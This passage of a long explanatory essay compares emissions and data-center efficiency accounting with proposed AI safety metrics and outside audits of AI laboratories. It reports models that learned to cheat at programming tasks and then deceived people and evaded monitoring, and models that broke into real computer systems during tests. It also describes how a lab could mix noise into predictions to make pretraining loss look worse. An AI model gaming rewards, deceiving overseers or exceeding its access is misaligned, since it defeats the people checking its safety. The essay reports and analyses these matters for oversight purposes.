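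Opponents reply that nobody can trace electricity through a grid, so matching by hour and place is at best a useful fiction. They would rather let companies build wherever a new wind farm displaces the most coal. They also fear that companies will buy less. Miranda Ballentine, who used to run an association of corporate clean energy buyers and whose consultancy signed the joint statement, worries that stricter rules would deter companies from signing long-term contracts when these are keeping the clean energy market going. Aaron Bergman of Resources for the Future, a think tank, told McDonnell that cost and difficulty could reduce the number of deals, which would be bad for emissions. An association of large buyers credits such contracts with 41 percent of the renewable energy added to the US grid in a decade. That figure includes every project with a corporate buyer, even those that would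 have gone ahead without one.

Much of the disagreement comes down to two quantities that nobody has measured well:

New clean power = clean power bought × share that would not otherwise exist

Suppose companies buy 100 million MWh of clean power a year under the current rules, and 20 percent of it, or 20 million MWh, would not otherwise exist. If hourly matching raised that share to 60 percent, purchases could fall by two-thirds before new clean power dropped below 20 million MWh. If it raised the share only to 30 percent, purchases could fall by no more than a third. Supporters could be right that the share would rise a lot, and opponents could also be right that purchases would fall a lot.

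Amazon and Meta would rather count the emissions that a purchase avoids. This comes closer to what matters for the climate, but it has the same weakness as carbon offsets, since someone has to estimate what would have happened without the purchase. Companies could also subtract the avoided emissions from their own. If the data center in the example paid for a new solar farm on a coal-heavy grid and avoided 1,920 tonnes a day, it could subtract them from its own 960 tonnes and report less than zero. It could then double its electricity use and still report zero. The Protocol is developing a measure of this kind, called Actions and Market Instruments, but so far plans to keep it separate from Scope 2, which would prevent that subtraction.

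Independent experts don't all side with one camp or the other. Michael Gillenwater, who wrote the 2018 critique of market-based accounting with Brander and is also a member of a Protocol working group, objected that the joint statement makes annual matching sound good. But he also told Insurance Journal that it is unclear whether the proposed changes would help the environment, because building more clean power matters most.

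### Nearly 1,100 responses

The consultation ran from October 2025 to the end of January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62 percent of them, and nonprofits and academics sent 13 percent. Feibus reports that 22 percent of respondents supported hourly matching, including 12 percent of the 429 companies that answered the question.

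The measured companies don't seem to have simply outvoted everyone else, because supporters appear to have been a minority among the other respondents too. If all 1,100 respondents answered the question, about 240 were in favor, including about 50 companies. That leaves about 190 supporters among the other 670 respondents, or 28 percent. The share would be somewhat higher if fewer people answered. Those 670 include industry associations and consultants, who may share the companies' interests, but GHG Protocol also found that nonprofits and academics were split.

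Deliverability did better, with more supporters than opponents among nonprofits, academics, government institutions, consultants and several other groups, though not among companies. The exemptions and the legacy clause were broadly popular, but some respondents thought these concessions would weaken the rule's effect on the climate, while others thought the rule would still discourage companies from buying clean power. Some wanted a different test instead, which would let companies claim clean electricity only from newer projects. That would address additionality more directly than hourly matching does.

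The consultation did not bind the Board, which could have gone ahead. Instead, in July 2026, it asked for more work on several market-based approaches that reflect "different theories of change" and returned the open questions to the working group. Feibus expects the final rule to include both hourly matching and a measure of avoided emissions as options.

Readers would learn more than they do now if companies had to publish every figure in the same place. If each company could choose which one to publish, Google would presumably publish an hourly figure and Amazon a figure for avoided emissions, and readers could not compare the two.

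The Board's decision also affects rules that other bodies have built on the Protocol. Feibus notes that almost half of Global Fortune 500 companies have net-zero targets that depend on the Protocol's methods. A stricter rule could put some of them behind on those targets even if they emit the same amount. In June 2026 the Science Based Targets initiative, which approves many of these targets, made hourly matching an optional extra in its revised standard.

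### How to calculate pretraining loss

AI developers train a large language model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict the next fragment, usually a word or part of one. Developers then use reinforcement learning to turn this general ability into useful skills, such as solving problems step by step.

Pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen, after the first stage. For each fragment, the tester looks up the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. With N fragments:

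Loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln(probability of each actual fragment)

Perplexity = e^loss

This loss is called cross-entropy. Suppose the test text has four fragments, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are about 1.39, 0.69, 0.69 and 1.39, so the loss is their average, 1.04, and the perplexity is 2.83. This means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely fragments each time. A perfect model would give every correct fragment a probability of 1, for a loss of zero and a perplexity of 1.

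OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as above, perplexity fell from 2.69 to 2.14, and the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct fragment rose from 37 to 47 percent. The scale is hard to interpret partly because this gain may seem modest for the difference between the first ChatGPT and a model that solves open problems in mathematics.

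A model can repeat text it has already seen, so the test text has to be new to it, and OpenAI uses its own private code. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI staff saying this code is still their best test and joking that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository for all of a company's code). OpenAI's engineers were therefore using the measure before anyone there proposed it as a safety limit.

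### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued for making perplexity a common measure of progress. He sees most of what AI developers do as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of text, and so considers better prediction a more basic sign of progress than any particular skill. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, he also argues that perplexity has remained reliable while benchmarks have gone out of date within months.

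Under Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that they would also agree on common tests and check one another's safety claims. Pachocki did not suggest where to set the first limit.

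Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, supported the idea a week later and called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say who would check that laboratories complied or what would happen to one that didn't.

Pachocki and OpenAI acknowledge some of the drawbacks. The reference to "other measurements" implies that perplexity is not enough on its own. Pachocki also wrote that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and this disadvantage makes the disclosure more credible. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits it had only a small amount of test text. The same post quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which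 abilities would appear at which level of loss. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to set a limit in advance. OpenAI can see in hindsight that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76, but the curve doesn't show what will happen at 0.70.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he identified three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

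Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures Kaplan gave for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3 but blocked GPT-4.5, the weaker model. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's index, but few people would dispute that o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o.

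Kaplan's second objection is that laboratories can change the figure through how they set up training or format the test. Most gaming makes a product look better, but a laboratory near a limit on loss would want its model to look worse. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is, because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur.

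A laboratory could also use a less obvious trick, mixing its model's predictions with random noise so that 80 percent of each probability comes from the model and 20 percent is spread evenly over a vocabulary of many thousands of fragments. The probability of a typical correct fragment would fall by about a fifth, and the loss would rise by −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then appear to have a loss of 0.98, close to GPT-3.5's. The laboratory could remove the noise afterward and recover its full model. An agreement could easily ban this trick, but it would have to specify how laboratories calculate the loss in much more detail than anyone has so far.

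Third, a limit on pretraining could push laboratories to do more reinforcement learning instead. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (2026), by the Chinese commentator 极客慢生活, connects the warning with Anthropic research from November 2025, in which models that had learned to cheat at programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in situations nobody had trained them for.

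This last objection is the least certain. Laboratories are already scaling up reinforcement learning as fast as they can afford to, so a limit on pretraining might not speed that up much. The effect would be larger if the limit freed computing power and staff from pretraining.

Kaplan wants to combine several measures: a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's own framework already has a threshold for the last, and METR's review of its August report showed how hard it is to measure. Anthropic and OpenAI both want more than one measure and want progress to wait for better monitoring. They differ mainly on how much weight to give loss. Kaplan also proposed outside evaluators who would work inside the laboratories, which neither OpenAI essay did, according to The Rupture Brief.

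### Why the companies' figures are not comparable

OpenAI tests its models on OpenAI's code and Anthropic tests its models on Anthropic's. If one company's code is more repetitive, it will be easier to predict, and that company's models will score better without being more capable.

Laboratories also split text into fragments in different ways. Suppose two models have the same total error of 1,000 on the same file, but one laboratory's software splits the file into 1,000 fragments and the other's into 800. The first laboratory reports a loss per fragment of 1.00 and the second reports 1.25. PUE had the same problem when operators put their meters in different places, and the 2011 task force addressed this by defining categories of measurement.

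According to oaoage, Kaplan holds that outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels. Even comparing slopes requires care, because if both models improve until their total error is 900, the first laboratory reports a fall of 0.10 and the second a fall of 0.125. Percentages solve that problem, since both figures fall by 10 percent, but they can't correct for the difference between two companies' code.

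The same doubt applies to OpenAI's curve. GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, and thezvi mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that part of the curve's shape is an artifact. He also points out that recent models train more on code, which would lower their loss on code especially.

Ivanov's work suggests that these problems are manageable. Ivanov tested models whose weights anyone can download on web pages, code and other material that appeared after their training data ended, and adjusted the scores for how each model splits text. Scores on the three kinds of text agreed closely, so Ord's concern about code may not matter much. Nobody can do the same with OpenAI's and Anthropic's private models unless the companies agree on a common text. They would have to give up some secrecy, and private code makes a good test because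 other developers have never had it. The common text would have to be new for each round, or laboratories could train on it.

### What a limit on loss would slow down

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for METR by fitting two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Going from GPT-3.5's 0.99 to 0.76 would take more than ten years at the old rate and about eighteen months at the new one. Laboratories that agreed on a limit 0.04 below their best model's loss could reach it in three months at the new rate, and would need their monitoring ready by then.

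The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) objects that publicly known events could explain most of the jump. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It solved the problem in about March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then had spare computing power to use. The steep part of the curve would then be a period of catching up rather than a new trend. gw argues that METR's post should at least have considered this explanation.

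Broader measures of capability didn't speed up in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note suggesting that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Before 2026 the mismatch was reversed. As thezvi notes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but differed little in loss, although OpenAI's products had improved enormously. Anyone who had followed only the loss would have missed that progress and might now be overestimating the latest gains.

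Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a limit on loss. The analysis used the loss and release date of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52 percent of the progress would continue, with a range of 35 to 75 percent.

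A limit on loss would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading laboratories' private models. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, especially since laboratories that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Halving the speed could still be worthwhile, and would be a large effect for a limit on a single number. But laboratories that complied with the limit could not assume their models had stopped becoming more dangerous.

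The result also helps in judging Kaplan's motives. Anthropic has an interest in measures it already uses, including its own index, and in keeping a competitor from defining the scale. But Ivanov, working at Aether, a separate research group, used different models and a different index and reached much the same conclusion about reinforcement learning and other later improvements. OpenAI's recent gains seem to come largely from pretraining, so a limit might restrict it where it is currently strongest, or might suit it if its competitors rely on pretraining even more. Nobody outside the laboratories can tell which, because their figures are not comparable. In the Scope 2 dispute, by contrast, anyone can estimate from published reports which companies would lose.

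### Rivals as critics

In both disputes, companies have been useful critics of measures that their competitors prefer. Kaplan answered OpenAI's proposal in less than two weeks, with figures for both companies' models. Google's and Amazon's disagreement has helped show what annual and hourly matching each leave out. But rivals have little reason to point out a flaw that suits all of them. If Bitterlin was right that the whole computer industry preferred not to discuss idle servers, competition between server makers would not have corrected PUE.

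Both disputes are about whether to use a figure that companies can calculate precisely (hourly matching, pretraining loss) or one that is closer to the real goal but harder to establish (avoided emissions, the speed-up of AI research). Neither has a purely technical answer, so it matters who chooses the measure.

The Scope 2 revision has a board with voting rules, published criteria and a consultation open to anyone. It also has to deal with eleven years of contracts and corporate targets based on the old rule, which is why the legacy clause matters so much to the companies. The argument about loss has so far taken place in essays on the laboratories' own websites, and any laboratory can ignore it. But nobody has yet signed a contract or set a target that depends on a limit, so laboratories could still easily agree on a common text, a way of splitting it and a treatment of reinforcement learning.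 Agreement would be much harder once a limit was in force.

They would have to do it faster than the Protocol has. It began its revision in 2022, the year OpenAI released GPT-3.5, and its board sent the central question back for more work a few weeks before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

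## Outside checks on reported figures

The board that revises the Scope 2 rules decides how companies should count their emissions, but someone else has to check whether they counted correctly. That check can be anything from reading a company's document to taking new measurements.

### Four kinds of check

Suppose a data center operator reports a PUE of 1.10 for the past year, and an AI laboratory says that a filter blocks questions about bioweapons in every conversation with its models. The table shows what an outsider could establish about each claim.

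| Check | The PUE of 1.10 | The filter |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | What the operator claims, and how it says it measured | What the laboratory claims, and how it says it knows |
| Assurance on the method | The operator put its meters where it said and calculated correctly | The laboratory followed its own procedure for testing the filter |
| Audit of the facts | Meter logs, fuel bills and equipment lists support the figure | Settings and logs show that the filter was on everywhere |
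| Independent measurement | The auditor's own meters give the same ratio | The filter blocks dangerous questions that outside testers wrote |

Checks lower in the table cost more and rely less on the company's word. Large technology companies' emissions figures mostly get a weaker form of the second check. For Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, Ernst & Young issued "review reports", which give what accountants call limited assurance. In a review, accountants question staff and look for numbers that don't make sense, but they test far fewer records than in a full examination.

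The filter example has a real counterpart. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months, covering 133 million exchanges with contractors. Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026 and downgraded its February verdict at the same time. A reviewer could have found the gap by checking the filter settings, but would probably have found nothing wrong by testing only the reasoning in the February report.

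None of these checks would catch gaming, such as moving batteries into the server racks.

### Europe's compulsory data center reports

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 Commission regulation require data centers with at least 500 kW of installed computing power to report to the authorities, unless they serve only defense or civil protection. Operators report their floor area, installed power, energy and water use, temperature settings, reuse of waste heat, use of renewable energy, data traffic and stored data. A European database uses these figures to calculate PUE and three similar ratios for water, waste heat and renewable energy. The first reports were due in September 2024 and the third in May 2026.

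Many operators did not report by the first deadline. In its first technical assessment, from 2025, the European Commission found that a little over a third of covered sites had reported. Averages from this sample may look too good, because operators with efficient sites and orderly records are probably the most likely to report. If the third that reported had an average PUE of 1.4 and the rest averaged 1.7, the true average would be 1.6.

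The public sees totals and averages by country and by type of site, but no figures for individual data centers. The directive requires operators to publish their information except where the law protects business secrets, but the 2024 regulation treats everything about an individual site in the database as confidential. Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope asked for such a clause while the Commission was drafting the rules, according to the journalism group Investigate Europe.

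Operators have a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A competitor could use a site's installed power and data traffic to work out how much spare capacity it has, and sometimes how much business a large customer does there. Critics reply that the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information, gives people a right to know about pollution and resource use near them. Someone who lives beside a data center in a dry region learns little from a national average for water use. The Commission could address much of this criticism by publishing each site's energy use, water use and PUE while withholding the rest. Google already publishes PUE for individual sites, so that figure can't be a serious secret for every operator.

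The EU rules don't require an independent auditor to check each report, though all operators use the same formulas. If the EU adopts its proposed PUE limits, a database of unchecked reports will be a weak basis for enforcing them.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on how to get truthful audits comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the experiment, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

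Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years, could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The average payment was about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

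The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 of them under the old system and randomly chose the other 233 for a new one, which differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within about two weeks.
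- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers compared each reading with its repeat:

Error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

They averaged this difference over the air and water pollutants. A score of zero meant that an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings on average, and a positive score meant that the auditor had reported more pollution than the repeat visits found.

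Near the end of the second year, the same colleges repeated readings at some plants under the old system too, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups:

| | Readings within the limit, according to repeat visits | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
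| New system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Under the old one, auditors often reported readings just below the limit. For particles in boiler smoke, 73 percent of their readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. They reported that 7 percent of the plants exceeded that limit, but on the repeat visits, 59 percent did.

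In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the difference can't be due to more honest auditors joining the new system.

The plants also became cleaner. A separate survey of both groups, about six months after the last audits, found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system and that the dirtiest plants had improved most. These plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

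The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat visits alone would do little if a plant could still hire a lenient auditor, and higher pay alone would leave room for side payments. The new system also did not end false reporting. Its auditors placed 39 percent of smoke readings just below the limit, while repeat visits found only 14 percent in that range. If the regulator had never punished anyone, the reports could have been just as accurate without any fall in pollution.

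The old Gujarat arrangement is common elsewhere. Companies generally choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, and carbon offset developers choose and pay the firms that verify their projects.

### How much an AI auditor needs to see

AI laboratories generally choose their outside evaluators too, and decide what to show them. Brundage and colleagues note that each laboratory negotiates its own contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

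| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | The proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
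| 3 | The same with still fewer assumptions, across more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything significant | Not yet feasible |

At the higher levels, an auditor might interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, its training records, the company's allocation of computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company could publish a shortened report and give the full one to its board and, in some cases, to regulators.

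Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check a company's claims and also judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The comparison with best practice matters because a company can follow its own safety framework fully even if that framework is weak. Auditors would also set their own tests instead of only confirming the company's results.

The proposal is less specific about payment than the Gujarat experiment. It calls for auditors to disclose financial ties, for standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a friendly auditor, and for waiting periods before people move between laboratories and audit firms. It also calls for research into ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Finally, it recommends an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the American body that oversees the accountants who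 audit public companies and can bar them from that work. Such a body could check auditors' work, as the repeat visits did in Gujarat.

Several contributors have an interest in the outcome because they work for organizations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, and people who have done audits know best what access they require.

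### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR has done more of this work in public than almost anyone else. It saw both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026 it carried out a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

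METR's review of 20 October 2026 examined the claim that, as of July, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing goals their developers did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the work as "relatively lightweight". They relied entirely on the internal version of the report, which contained material that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and did not inspect the company's systems or interview its staff for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review.

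METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. Reassurance based on limited capability weakens as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made a broader case, arguing that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment.

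Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples withheld from the published version also led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion and still reject much of the argument for it, because a method that would miss most problems adds little to what the reviewer already believes. For example, a reviewer might start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the risk is high. If the company's methods would produce a verdict of "low" 90 percent of the time when the risk is low and 70 percent of the time when it is high, that verdict should lower the reviewer's estimate only to about 16 percent (0.14 ÷ 0.86).

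The review is a much stronger check than publication alone, because METR read confidential material and published its disagreement. But METR assessed Anthropic's argument and did not audit the facts in the report or measure the risk itself.

### Deeper access and more redactions

METR also does its own measurements. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its own hardest software tasks, using the kind of remote access that customers have. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, so METR could not find the limit of its abilities, which made the measurement less useful as an outside check. METR judged, partly from a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR wrote that a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more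 information from the company.

Anthropic has since given METR far more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

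On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. If faster progress is dangerous, that is a safety reason for the redactions, but a company would also want them for commercial reasons.

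The lightweight October review reached the public without redactions, while the November assessment drew on much better evidence, most of which readers can't see. METR reduced this problem by negotiating the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment, particularly since, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

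Preparing for an outside check can lead a company to find what it missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 test records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering records for METR, the company noticed some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar severity. No law required the second search, and without METR's involvement the fourth incident might have gone unnoticed.

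### Can METR be independent?

METR is funded by donations and has not accepted money from AI companies. It also declines donations from employees of frontier laboratories, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies it assesses. It is still less financially dependent on those companies than auditors under Gujarat's old system were on the plants that paid them.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants, and also considers it too small for the job. The most serious objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

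That last objection applies regardless of METR's integrity. An evaluator that doesn't need a company's money may still need its access, and so has a reason to avoid losing it. But in October METR published a harsh assessment that Anthropic could have vetoed and didn't. This is good evidence of how both organizations behaved on that occasion, but it doesn't show what would happen if METR found a risk serious enough to stop a product or delay a share offering.

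### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on what a company's staff feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

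The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information, and an employee can break it while trying in good faith to inform an evaluator. Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the researchers shared, what their instructions were and whether OpenAI applied its rules consistently. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to judge.

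Whoever was right, other employees who aren't sure what an evaluator is allowed to know will probably say less. Laboratories could reduce this uncertainty by agreeing with evaluators in advance on what staff may discuss, and by letting staff ask someone other than their managers when they are unsure. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established practice.

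### Auditors by 31 December

Governments have begun to ask for outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies have until the end of the year to set up their own safety monitoring teams and bring in outside auditors. The accord has no penalties for missing the date, and *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding".

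The companies have to hire auditors by 31 December, but the minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set a January date for reviews by their boards. For the first month, an auditor may have only the company's own documents to audit against. This could work if the auditors help write a demanding standard, but the standard could also end up fitting what the chosen auditors can do.

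Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't require them. SB 315 makes the developer responsible for getting audited, and the developer will presumably also choose and pay the auditor.

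| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Standard | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Gujarat system | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Legal pollution limits | Little directly, since reports go to the regulator |
| METR's October review | Anthropic | METR's donors | Whether the evidence supports Anthropic's claim | The whole review, though Anthropic could have vetoed it |
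| METR's November assessment | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR's own judgment of the evidence | The conclusions, without most of the key evidence |
| White House accord | Each company | Presumably each company | Minimum controls due in January 2027 | None of the first deadlines is about publication |
| Illinois, from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | The law's requirements, including any it lets developers define | Depends on how much of an audit companies may withhold |

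None of the AI arrangements in the table has an outsider assign the auditor or repeat a random sample of the work. Illinois could add both by regulation or amendment before 2028, for example by charging developers a fee and using it to pay auditors.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Companies object that audits are expensive and slow. For the largest laboratories, the fee would be trivial. Staff time and delay would be a larger burden, especially if an auditor has to finish before a release. The Gujarat fee was nearly twice the old price, but audits at the old price often produced false reports. A very cheap audit of an AI company would deserve the same suspicion. Smaller developers have a better argument, since an audit costs them a larger share of their revenue. This is one reason to limit such duties to large companies, as Illinois does.

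Secrecy is the harder objection, since laboratories have good reasons to withhold some safety information. Giving a few evaluators deep access avoids publishing that information, but each evaluator could leak it. Laboratories already accept that risk with thousands of employees, and companies in other industries accept it with their accountants and security testers. The risk justifies strict handling rules and some redaction, but it doesn't justify letting the company alone decide which findings to redact. A neutral third party could settle disagreements over redactions.

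The shortage of qualified people may be the tightest limit on outside checks. METR lists about 25 technical staff on its website, and sending six people to each of the six companies in the accord would take 36. Other organizations can do part of the work, and Anthropic is also using SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. But access is only useful to people who know what to look for. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. Many of the people with the most relevant experience work, or recently worked, at the laboratories, so a strict independence rule would shrink the pool further.

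Audits also go out of date. METR's October review covered Anthropic's models as of July, and in November the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse when those conditions change. A new release would then require another check, and so still more auditors.

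## How far the comparison between energy metrics and AI safety holds

The argument that AI safety disclosures will repeat the history of energy metrics has four steps:

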